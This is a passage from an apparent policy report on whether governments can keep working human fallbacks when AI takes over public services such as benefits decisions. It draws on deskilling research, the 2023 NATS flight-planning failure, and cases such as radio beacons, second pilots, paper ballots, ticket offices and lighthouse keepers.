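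The researcher would then need to know how well the main system was performing when each decision was made. Otherwise, they would mix up cases like Phoenix with cases like Loran-C. Somebody other than the office that wanted the saving should measure this performance. Michigan shows why, since its agency used MiDAS for almost two years before it stopped the computer from deciding fraud cases.

The researcher would need to follow every fallback on the list for the same length of time, perhaps 20 years, whether or not anything happened to it. They should check its funding each year and periodically check whether it still worked. They should also record how much money each cut saved and how often the main system failed, so that cuts that prove harmless count as successes. A cut that has done no harm so far should be recorded as undecided, because the main system may not have failed yet.

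About 100 independent cases would be enough to estimate, within 10 percentage points either way, what share of fallbacks governments cut. The sample would have to be larger if many of the fallbacks backed up the same technology, as in the two GPS cases.

Governments could start collecting this evidence for AI now. For each high-impact use in their AI inventories, US agencies could record how many staff can still do the work without the AI, and update the figure every year. Researchers in the 2030s could then see which fallbacks had survived, without waiting for something to go wrong.

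## Would a fallback that is still funded work when called on?

The benefits agency expects its 100 standby caseworkers to cover 20 percent of its claims, which assumes that each of them can still decide 20 claims a week without the AI. After ten years, some will be out of practice, some will never have worked without AI, and the claims may have become longer and more numerous. Even if its funding was never cut, the team might then cover less than half of what the agency expects, and the agency's accounts would not show the shortfall.

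How likely a funded fallback is to work depends mainly on the kind of work. Pilots and doctors seem to get worse at judgement tasks that automation does for them, though the studies are small. It is more certain that staff would struggle with the volume of work. When Britain's automated flight-planning system failed in 2023, staff working by hand could process fewer than one flight plan in ten. Workers at Ukrainian electricity companies and a Norwegian aluminium producer have taken over by hand with some success, but these companies still had manual controls and people who knew how to use them.

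### How automation takes away practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why human backups decay. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left operators the rest, much of it emergencies. An emergency takes more skill than a normal day because the usual actions may not work, but the operator has spent the normal days watching the machine. Bainbridge argued that a former expert may be a beginner again by the time they have to take over.

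Watching does little to maintain the skill. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch closely for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators also need a sense of the current state of the process, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. A caseworker who took over from a failed AI would start with thousands of half-decided claims and no sense of where they stood.

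The standby team avoids much of this as long as it decides live claims every week. But a manager could improve the agency's accuracy figures by giving every claim to the AI, which makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, and asking the team to monitor it. The team would keep its 100 posts and its budget, but the caseworkers would no longer practise deciding claims.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. If 7 percent of the original caseworkers leave each year, about 48 of the 100 will remain after ten years and 23 after twenty. Their replacements would have to learn the job from live claims, if the agency still gave them any, or from colleagues who remembered it. Recruits may also be scarce if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people stop learning a task once they expect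 AI to do it.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice in their normal work. This is awkward for a finance ministry, which would expect training costs to fall as the AI improved.

### Which skills fade

People don't lose all their skills at the same rate. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in a real flight.

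The pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer turned off, but most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft, though they were somewhat rusty.

Navigation was much worse. Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer and asked the pilots to navigate by older radio beacons, which they had all learned to use but no longer practised with. Only one pilot flew the whole sequence without an error. Seven misjudged the point where they would have to abandon a landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Nearly all of them could still operate the beacon equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

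The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings and gave the pilots false instrument readings. The pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases, but often did not identify it in time. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. Pilots who said they practised puzzling readings in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suspected that the training covered only a few familiar failures. If so, an agency that runs the same drill every year may not be preparing its staff for unfamiliar ones.

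Deciding a benefits claim is more like navigating than steering, because the caseworker has to keep track of which rules apply, notice when two documents disagree and work out which one is wrong. If the comparison holds, a caseworker would lose the ability to decide a difficult claim long before forgetting how to open a file and fill in the form.

The experiment by Casner and colleagues can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they started using automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. The researchers took this as a sign that following the automation closely preserves skills, but less attentive pilots might have navigated worse anyway.

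Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a loss in a study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the sample as 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors and the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

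Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other things also changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Only 648 of the later procedures were done without AI, and those patients may have differed from the ones who got AI. Three months also seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill. Some of the drop could be a change of habit, such as waiting for the AI to point something out, which might wear off quickly once the AI was gone.

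The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later prospective trial, still described the evidence as scarce. The trial does not exactly replicate the Polish study because it measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The 6-point drop is best treated as an early warning, not as an estimate of how quickly officials would lose their skills.

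*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally that a person who does worse without a tool may only be missing the tool rather than have lost skill, as an accountant is slower without a spreadsheet. The Polish comparison largely avoids this problem because the doctors worked without AI in both periods. The distinction makes little difference to an agency during an outage, since it needs decisions and has no AI either way. It matters more for preparation, because practice restores a lost skill, while a simple checklist or the old rules engine might replace a missing tool.

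### Do people who review AI decisions stay able to make them?

An agency that has given all its live claims to the AI may still count its reviewers as a fallback. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee these algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty system look safe. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before depending on it.

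Green was writing about catching errors, which is easier in one respect than replacing the AI, because the reviewer starts with an answer. Reviewers who can't reliably tell a bad decision from a good one seem unlikely to make good decisions from scratch. Lumbroso (2026) adds in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that someone can approve an AI's output without understanding any of it. An agency could therefore have years of signed approvals without knowing whether the people who signed them could decide a claim themselves.

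Later experiments suggest that how people review AI output matters. Lumbroso cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources people could check, or inconsistencies they could notice, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. A caseworker who reads the original documents probably keeps more skill than one who reads the AI's summary, though this takes longer and a busy manager may discourage it.

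Reviewers can also learn the AI's mistakes. In a 2025 study of medical training by Vicente and colleagues, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, trainees who had received biased AI advice repeated the bias when they later decided alone, though they were also slightly more accurate on cases the AI had got right. If the benefits agency switched off its AI because of a systematic error, caseworkers who had learned the job from that AI might go on making the same error by hand, a correlated failure between the AI and its human fallback.

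### When there are too few people

In the best-documented recent case, a lack of skill was not the main problem. NATS, which runs air traffic control over most of Britain, uses software to turn airlines' flight plans into a form that controllers can use. According to NATS, staff did most of this by hand in the late 1990s. Software took over much of the work in 2004, and the current system, introduced in 2018, had processed more than 15 million plans without causing a delay.

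On the morning of 28 August 2023, the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed near both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, which share the code DVL. The software confused the two, calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid sending controllers bad data. The backup computer ran the same software, processed the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

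When NATS's flight planning software failed, staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but far too slowly to replace it. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software handled about 800 plans in a busy hour and staff could enter about 60, or 7.5 percent. NATS had only seven terminals for manual entry at its main centre, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. Its second centre also had terminals, but nobody there had learned to enter a full plan on them.

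NATS had to restrict traffic, first to 360 flights an hour at 11:00 and then to 30 by 13:00. Engineers restored the system after six hours, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, some of them for days. The review panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. No safety incidents resulted, so the fallback achieved NATS's main aim of keeping aircraft safe while most of the service stopped.

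NATS told the panel that covering 80 percent of the software's work by hand would take about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year. The panel agreed that this was not justified. By the break-even rule, staff who prevented 80 percent of the loss would have paid for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every five and a half to seven and a half years. The system had failed once in just under five years, so on cost alone the decision was fairly close. The panel also accepted NATS's objection that manual entry on that scale would produce so many errors that it would be unsafe. A standby team large enough to do the work may therefore be worse than a temporary limit on the service.

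The panel still asked NATS to look for smaller improvements that would keep more flights moving. A benefits agency has more room for these because most claims, unlike aircraft in the air, can wait a few days. But the agency might have to manage without its AI for weeks, much longer than the six hours that would be a crisis in air traffic control.

### Records and knowledge that go out of date

The NATS failure also showed how quickly stored records can go out of date. Controllers had four hours of flight data when the software stopped, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff could type in only a limited amount, and most of it had to be updates to flights already in the air. NATS estimated that after about two hours staff would be unable to keep up with the changes, however much data it had stored. A benefits agency's files would go out of date more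 slowly, but after a month without the AI, caseworkers would be working from old addresses, wages and rents, and correcting them would take time away from new claims.

Some of the knowledge NATS needed was outside the organisation. A NATS engineer had to travel to the site to restart the system, which took an hour and a half. More than four hours passed before anyone contacted the manufacturer, whose engineers found the solution in about 30 minutes. The manufacturer told the panel that NATS's own engineers could not reasonably have been expected to find it. Calling the supplier is a sensible plan when a system has a technical fault, but not when the system has been withdrawn.

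An agency can also lose knowledge of individual cases by reorganising the work. In Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart describe an overhaul of Quebec's social assistance that began in 2025. Each client previously had an agent who followed the file from beginning to end. Now algorithms help determine eligibility, and officials in different regions each handle part of the file. Tusikov and Haggart report that staff wrongly told one man he was ineligible, and they argue that the lack of an agent who knew his file made the mistake worse.

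The article is an opinion piece by two critics of government AI, and officials gave people wrong information long before algorithms, so the reorganisation may not have caused that mistake. It still matters for fallback. If every official knows only one step, the agency can employ plenty of people and have nobody who can take a claim from application to payment. Retraining those officials would be easier than hiring new people, but the first day of an outage would be too late to start.

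### A workload that has grown

A standby team's coverage also depends on how much work arrives. In an August 2026 study, Schmitz and colleagues found 84 potential cases of AI-assisted surges in demand on government, and they distinguish between more requests and more complicated ones. The distinction matters for a fallback because a limit on claims per person would slow a surge of short claims but would not reduce the work of handling a claim that has grown from two pages to 20. The study's example from Brazil, a temporary disability benefit, involves more complicated requests rather than a larger number of them.

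Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries, began with 2,288 services that might have been affected, and kept 84 cases. Each case had to have a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, some evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source who blamed AI for the change. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. Nine cases involved benefits and social protection. The researchers did not try to prove that AI caused any of the surges or to estimate how common they are, and officials may find AI a convenient explanation for a backlog that has other causes.

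Australia's workplace tribunal is an example of the difficulty. It received 44,039 cases in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year, itself a record. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 20 percent above the previous year's. According to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026), the tribunal attributed the growth partly to AI and partly to more people representing themselves. These causes are hard to separate, because AI is one reason people feel able to do without a lawyer.

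Several modest changes can add up to a large loss of coverage. Suppose the benefits agency still has money for 100 standby caseworkers but can fill only 80 of the posts. Claims have become longer and the caseworkers are out of practice, so each decides 15 a week instead of 20. Weekly claims have risen by 55 percent, as they did in some German social courts, and now total 15,500. The team would decide 1,200 claims a week, or just under 8 percent, although it is still funded to cover 20 percent.

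The agency could reduce demand during an outage by charging fees or requiring people to apply in person. Schmitz and colleagues found that such measures are the fastest to introduce but can shut out people with genuine claims. The agency might also have made its rules harder to apply by hand. Bainbridge noted that a computer can weigh more factors than a person, using more exact criteria. An agency that set payments with a 200-variable formula because its AI could handle it would need a simpler emergency rule before any caseworker could take over.

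### Where people did take over by hand

In December 2015, hackers took control of computers at Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 230,000 people. The hackers had disabled equipment that let operators control the substations remotely, so workers went to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours, and some breakers remained under manual control for more than two months (Zetter, 2016, *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid*).

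Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network to ransomware in March 2019. BBC News reported in *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019) that the company refused to pay the hackers and kept making aluminium, using pen and paper in place of computers. Workers switched production lines to manual operation, and in some places retired colleagues came back to show them how. The attack still cost the company £45m.

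These cases are evidence that organisations can return to manual work after automating, even when they have to improvise under pressure. But the breakers and production lines still had manual controls, most of the workforce was still employed, and at Norsk Hydro people who remembered the old methods were willing to help. Zetter noted that many American power companies lacked the manual backup that helped Ukraine, even though their control systems were more advanced.

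The work was also different, because closing a breaker is a physical action with an obvious result. It is closer to the hand-eye skills that Casner's pilots kept than to the navigation they struggled with, and the number of substations did not grow during the emergency. A benefits agency that had kept most of its caseworkers and its old software, and could call on some recent retirees, might do about as well as Norsk Hydro, but one that had let 400 of its 500 caseworkers go ten years earlier would have far less to improvise with.

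### The enrichment paradox model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to describe the loss of skill mathematically. Their model has two variables, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. They change over time as follows:

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of change of D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

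The first equation balances learning against forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (the 1 − D term), and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. The constants α and β set the speed of learning and forgetting, respectively, and ε lets someone with no skill start again slowly. In the second equation, K is the AI's capability compared with an expert's. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

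The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. Here, a better AI makes human skill collapse. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people and found that average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at a K of 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85, though it moved between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the other settings.

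The exact threshold hardly matters for an AI that outperforms staff, because once K reaches 1, any delegation eventually leads to complete delegation and no human skill. This result is largely built into the model, where people delegate whenever the AI is better and no rule or budget stops them. A government, however, can decide who uses the AI. In the same equations, someone who never delegates keeps full skill however good the AI becomes, so an agency might preserve more skill by having a few caseworkers decide claims entirely without AI than by having everyone do a little work without it.

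Park and colleagues also claim that a perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable. With K at 0.9, human capability (H) settled at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time, because each failure forced people to practise. This quantifies Bainbridge's point about reliable systems. But if the quality of the service equals K when the AI works and H when it doesn't, average quality is 0.90 with the perfect AI and about 0.76 with the unreliable one. The unreliable AI keeps staff more skilled but makes the service worse. Perfect reliability becomes dangerous only if the government can lose the AI for some other reason, as agencies did when the president banned Claude.

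Planned practice helps less than the paper's headline figure suggests. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more capability than the baseline, but that was an increase from 0.159 to only 0.305, less than a third of full skill.

The calibration supports some of this but not the threshold. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in four fields, using a single measured decline in each. With one number and one unknown, the model is bound to fit, so the fit is not a test. The numbers are also shaky:

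- For aviation, they used a 38 percent decline over 20 years. This matches the six of Casner's 16 pilots who missed one heading. Across all eight navigation tasks, the pilots made errors on 27 of 160 opportunities, or 17 percent, which would give less than half the forgetting rate. Neither figure is really a decline, since nobody tested the pilots beforehand.
- For colonoscopy, the fitted rate would have doctors losing about two-thirds of their unaided ability within a year. Three months of data can't support that.
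- For education, they relied on an experiment in which students who had practised with GPT-4 did 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that this result is sensitive to how the analysis allows for the small number of classes.

A broader test used maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fitted the scores well with only three parameters. But scores can fall for many reasons other than delegation, and a gradual decline is no evidence for or against a sudden collapse. Park and colleagues accept this, and describe the threshold as a hypothesis that no long-term study has yet tested.

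The paper's most alarming claim is that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries to recover. It gives about 2,000 time units for capability to rise from zero to one half after people stop using AI. Solving its equation with the same settings gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. If a time unit is a month, that is under eight years. An agency that could still hire teachers or copy another country's training course might recover sooner, but it would need the fallback within days.

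## Which fallbacks survived better technology, and what kept them?

Some fallbacks have survived for decades after better or cheaper technology arrived. The US government still runs more than 700 ground radio beacons for aircraft, although GPS does the job better. Airliners still carry two pilots, although automation does most of the flying. American voters have gone back to paper ballots, England has kept its railway ticket offices, and Canada still has lighthouse keepers.

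In all five cases, people outside the budget office used the capacity regularly and would have noticed losing it. Usually someone outside that office could also block the cut. Most of these fallbacks shrank anyway. A standby team at the benefits agency would have much less protection, because claimants don't see who decides their claims and the agency can cut the team without outside approval.

### Radio beacons in case GPS fails

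A VOR is a ground beacon whose signal shows a pilot the direction to or from the station. In December 2011 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, proposed to rely mainly on GPS and keep only a minimum network of beacons. *FAA Plans Cuts to VOR Network* (Thurber, 2012) reported that 80 percent of the 967 beacons were past their service life and that replacing them all would cost more than $1 billion. Boldmethod's *The FAA Is Shutting Down 308 VORs, Is Yours One Of Them?* puts the cost of running the network at about $110 million a year.

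That was about three times the budget of Loran-C, the other land-based backup to GPS, which the government had closed in 2010. Cost can't explain why the cheaper backup closed first, but the number of users probably can. Few people still had Loran receivers by 2010, while many pilots of light aircraft had no approved GPS equipment. In its reply to public comments, the FAA (2012) said that about 19 percent of general aviation aircraft had such equipment, and that 97 percent of aircraft that filed more than 100 instrument flight plans a year had GPS. The pilots who depended on the beacons were therefore mostly occasional users.

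These pilots had organisations to speak for them. The FAA received 330 comments, but 185 of them were about noise and pollution around New York. Among the others, the Defense Department worried about losing ground beacons of every type, and Nebraska's aviation department asked the FAA to keep VORs available. AOPA, an association of private pilots, says in *FAA begins decommissioning VORs* that early proposals would have removed about 500 beacons and that its arguments brought the number down to 308. As a lobby group, AOPA has reason to overstate its influence, but the final policy, FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016), describes taking advice from industry and lists military need among the reasons to keep a beacon.

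Removing a beacon also took work, because the FAA had to invite comments on it, redesign the routes and landing procedures that used it, and reissue the charts. AOPA expected about 7,700 chart revisions. According to FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025), the law requires the older airways to run from beacon to beacon, and airlines must carry some means of navigation that doesn't use GPS. The FAA needed a separately funded programme to remove 300 beacons, whereas a finance ministry could abolish the standby team by changing one line in a budget.

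Deborah Lawrence, who manages the FAA's navigation programmes, reported in April that the agency had completed 215 of 303 planned beacon removals and would close the removal programme in July for lack of money (*FAA Navigation Programs Update*, 2026). It would keep some beacons that it had meant to remove. A tight budget therefore saved part of the fallback, though perhaps not for long, because the agency can't afford to renew it either. Most of the equipment is more than 30 years old, and the FAA has no contract for buying new beacons. Lawrence lists stripping some of the old beacons for parts as one option.

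The network may already be less useful than its size suggests. FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal to mark the gaps on pilots' charts, says that many beacons are out of service and that coverage has become too complicated for every pilot to work out. There is still no money to fix this, even though GPS interference is becoming more common. In January 2026, a disturbance in the upper atmosphere also interrupted the satellite service that gives aircraft vertical guidance towards a runway, throughout the service's coverage area. Three months later, Lawrence described a full-scale replacement of the beacons as unaffordable.

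The FAA is expanding the backup that airlines use while the one for light aircraft wears out. In 2012 the airlines asked for more distance-measuring stations, which let an airliner's flight computer work out its position without GPS, and the FAA plans to add about 123 by 2035. This may be the right priority, because airlines carry far more people. It also suggests that whether a fallback survives depends a good deal on who uses it.

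### The second pilot

Many airliners used to have a third crew member in the cockpit, and pilots' unions fought to keep the seat. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in February 1968 but had to fly the type with a crew of three until 1981, as Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts. The FAA approved another jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two in August 1980. To avert a strike, President Reagan set up the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) to review that decision.

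The task force found that two people could fly the aircraft safely without a third, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. *How Many Pilots?*, a short history of the third seat, reports the union's position that two pilots were not unsafe but three were safer. The union may well have been right, but once an official body had accepted two as safe enough, the extra safety was no longer a strong reason to pay for a third.

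Manufacturers now propose that one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). European rules require two pilots on every passenger jet, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether the new arrangement would be as safe. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated."

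The researchers went through the flight one emergency at a time and asked what a second pilot contributes to each:

- A colleague notices that a pilot has collapsed or become confused after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation study. Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that does this as accurately.
- A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.
- If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask before they can no longer help themselves. One of the two pilots would be asleep.
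- In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. Nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot came back.

They also pointed out that the lone pilot would have to stay belted in for up to two and a half hours, although healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

The finding is fairly weak. The manufacturers had not given details of the systems they planned to use, so Rutten and colleagues often could not judge whether those systems would help. Some of the experiments involved few pilots. Failing to show that an arrangement is safe is also different from showing that it is dangerous. But even a weak finding was enough to keep the second pilot, because the rules required the manufacturers to prove their case. In a budget review, by contrast, the manager who wants to keep 100 caseworkers usually has to prove that the agency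 needs them.

EASA has not permanently ruled out reduced-crew operations. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. On its page about the research, EASA says it will now concentrate on "smart cockpit" technology for crews of two, and that this technology might make new arrangements possible in the longer term. ALPA, the main North American pilots' union, warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended.

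IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, quoted the European finding in a paper for the assembly of the United Nations' aviation body. In December 2026 cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers joined the pilots' campaign through the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF). In its announcement, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the ITF accused manufacturers of cutting costs. Flying with fewer pilots may not save much for now. Rutten and colleagues expected no financial benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of that. The second pilot has therefore not yet faced the kind of savings target that the Dutch government has set for its civil service.

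A regulator can also change its mind quickly. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew permission for a single pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and widespread rule-breaking (Godlewski 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Within a month, the agency's head was supporting a search for another way to allow it (Daleo 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). These are small jets that their owners had been flying alone for years, so the case is weak evidence about airliners. It does suggest that users can press a regulator to allow a smaller crew as well as to keep a larger one.

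### Paper ballots in US elections

After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress paid states to replace their punch-card and lever voting machines. Many counties bought touchscreen machines that kept no paper record of each vote. These were convenient and easier for many disabled voters to use, but a recount could only repeat the machine's original total.

A 2006 race for Congress in Florida exposed the weakness of paperless voting machines. Touchscreens in Sarasota County recorded no choice in that race for about 18,000 voters, and the winning margin was under 400 votes. Without paper records, nobody could find out what those voters had intended. Florida passed a law the next year to return to paper. Russian interference in the 2016 election prompted other states to follow. Virginia gave up its paperless machines in September 2017, two months before it elected a governor. Congress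 provided $380 million for election security in 2018 and another $425 million at the end of 2019. The share of votes with a paper record rose from about 80 percent in 2016 to roughly 98 percent in 2024.

Georgia first used its new paper-producing voting machines statewide in 2020 and tested the fallback that November, when officials counted all of the roughly five million presidential votes by hand in about a week. No standby team in the benefits agency could cover every claim that way. But counting votes is much simpler than deciding claims, so counties could bring in large numbers of people and train them quickly.

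This is the only one of the five fallbacks that clearly grew. It also differs from the others because states had first given it up, and because the machines that replaced it were never shown to be better at the part of the job that mattered, convincing the losing side. In that respect, the machines resemble Canada's Phoenix pay system more than GPS.

### Ticket offices in England

In July 2023 train companies, with the government's support, proposed to close most of England's roughly 1,000 ticket offices. Passengers bought about one ticket in eight there, compared with more than four in five in the mid-1990s. The companies wanted to move staff from the ticket windows to concourses and platforms.

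Under the industry's rules, the train companies had to put up notices and consult two passenger watchdogs, Transport Focus and London TravelWatch. If a watchdog objected, the decision passed to the transport secretary. The consultation drew about 750,000 responses, many from or on behalf of disabled and older people, who would have lost most. The rail unions also campaigned against the plan. The watchdogs objected, and on 31 October 2023 the transport secretary asked the companies to withdraw the plan.

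The decision kept the offices open but did not reverse the fall in their use. If passengers continue to buy online, each office will cost more per ticket sold, and the same proposal could return with stronger figures to support it.

### Lighthouse keepers in Canada

Canada's lighthouses no longer need anyone to run the light. In 2010 the Coast Guard still had keepers at 27 lighthouses in British Columbia, 23 in Newfoundland and Labrador and one in New Brunswick. The keepers report local weather and sea conditions, which matter to small boats and floatplanes, and sometimes help people in trouble. Britain, which has a similar maritime tradition, automated its last staffed lighthouse in 1998.

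The Canadian government tried to withdraw lighthouse keepers in the 1990s and again in 2009. Mariners, pilots, coastal communities and the keepers' union protested, and both times ministers backed down before removing all the keepers. In 2010 a Senate committee recommended keeping them. No regulator had to consent to the cuts, so only political pressure protected the keepers.

Protests protected the stations less well against decay. In 2024 the Coast Guard announced that it would withdraw the keepers from Carmanah Point and Pachena Point, on the west coast of Vancouver Island, because the ground under the stations was unstable. A geological report is harder to campaign against than a budget cut. The government could have paid for new buildings on safer ground, but that would have been a new investment in a job it had twice tried to abolish.

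### Comparing four explanations

The table summarises the cases. The costs are only roughly comparable, and for three of the fallbacks the main cost is wages.

| Fallback | Who would have lost | Who could stop the cut | Regular use | Cost | Did it shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Private pilots, the military | The FAA, after comments on each beacon | By a minority of aircraft | About $110 million a year for the full network | Yes, by about a fifth so far |
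| Second pilot | Pilots, passengers | Aviation regulators | Every flight | A second salary on each flight | The third seat went after 1981 |
| Paper ballots | Voters and candidates in close races | State legislatures, election officials, courts | Every election | $805 million in federal election security grants, 2018–2019 | No, it grew |
| Ticket offices | Disabled and older passengers, staff | The transport secretary, once a watchdog objected | About one ticket in eight | Wages and premises | Yes in use, though the offices stayed |
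| Lighthouse keepers | Mariners, floatplane pilots, coastal towns | Ministers | Daily weather reports | Wages and supplies for remote sites | Yes, most recently in 2024 |

These cases were chosen because the fallback survived, so a feature they share is weak evidence of what kept them. Fallbacks that governments cut may have had the same feature. Comparing the survivors with similar fallbacks that were lost is a fairer test.

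Daily use probably helps a fallback survive by creating people who will notice its loss and object. It is clearly not enough, though, and whether anyone listens to those people depends on other things. All five surviving fallbacks were in regular use, while Loran-C and celestial navigation, which the government gave up, had few regular users left. But other fallbacks were lost despite daily use. The third crew member worked on every flight. Canada's pay advisers were fixing pay until the government replaced them. London Underground had closed nearly all its ticket offices by the end of 2015, although some passengers still used them.

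**Fallbacks may survive because an organised group benefits from them.** Private pilots, airline pilots, rail passengers and coastal communities all had somebody to campaign for them. Paper ballots count against this explanation, because the computer scientists and voting campaigners who pressed for them had little to gain personally. So does the loss of the third cockpit seat, because the union that now defends the second pilot also fought to keep a third crew member and lost. Organised groups seem better at delaying a cut than at preventing it. United's pilots, for example, kept a third crew member in the 737 for 13 years.

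**A fallback may survive because a regulator must consent to its removal.** The second pilot is the best evidence for this. The pilots' union wanted to keep both the second pilot and the flight engineer, and both worked every day, so neither the union nor daily use explains why only the second pilot stayed. The difference was the official finding on safety. The English ticket offices offer some support, although the watchdogs could only object and a minister made the final decision. Lighthouse keepers are evidence against it because they survived without any regulator. The beacons are hard to classify because the FAA was both the regulator and the body that wanted the cut. Britain's air traffic control also had a regulator, but the review after the 2023 failure did not call for a large manual staff.

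**A recent scare** explains only the survival of paper ballots well. Ticket offices and lighthouse keepers survived without one, and recent trouble with GPS has not led to funding for new beacons. Fear can also fade. After a Germanwings pilot locked out his colleague and crashed an airliner in 2015, European airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times, but the German airlines had dropped the rule by 2017. Paper ballots lasted longer because states had bought the equipment and changed their laws by the time the fear faded.

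The need for someone else's consent explains the outcomes somewhat better than the other three, mainly because of the contrast between the third seat and the second, though this judgement is tentative with so few cases. It is also less encouraging for human fallback than it seems, because regulators gave up the third seat once they were satisfied that two people were enough. A regulator who asks only whether AI does the job as well as staff will eventually say yes, since the AI considered here does it better.

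Rutten and colleagues took a more useful approach in their European research on the second pilot by looking mainly at what would happen when something went wrong. They found the second pilot hard to replace in those situations. An uneventful cruise would probably go about as well with one pilot at the controls as with two. A regulator who examined the benefits agency in the same way would ask how many claims it could decide in the week after losing its AI, as well as how many the AI gets right.

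Only the beacons and lighthouses closely resemble a function in which AI outperforms staff. GPS is better than a VOR beacon for most purposes, and an automatic light doesn't need a keeper. In the other three cases, the replacement was worse at something people cared about, such as checking a colleague's decision, proving who won an election or helping a blind passenger buy a ticket. The beacons and lighthouses are also the only two cases in which the equipment or the sites are now wearing out.

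### Would any of this protect back-office staff?

A standby team in the benefits agency could be used every day if it kept deciding live claims, but nobody outside the agency would see that. Passengers can see when a ticket office has closed, but claimants get the same letter whether a caseworker or the AI made the decision, so they would have no way of knowing if the agency cut its team from 100 people to 75.

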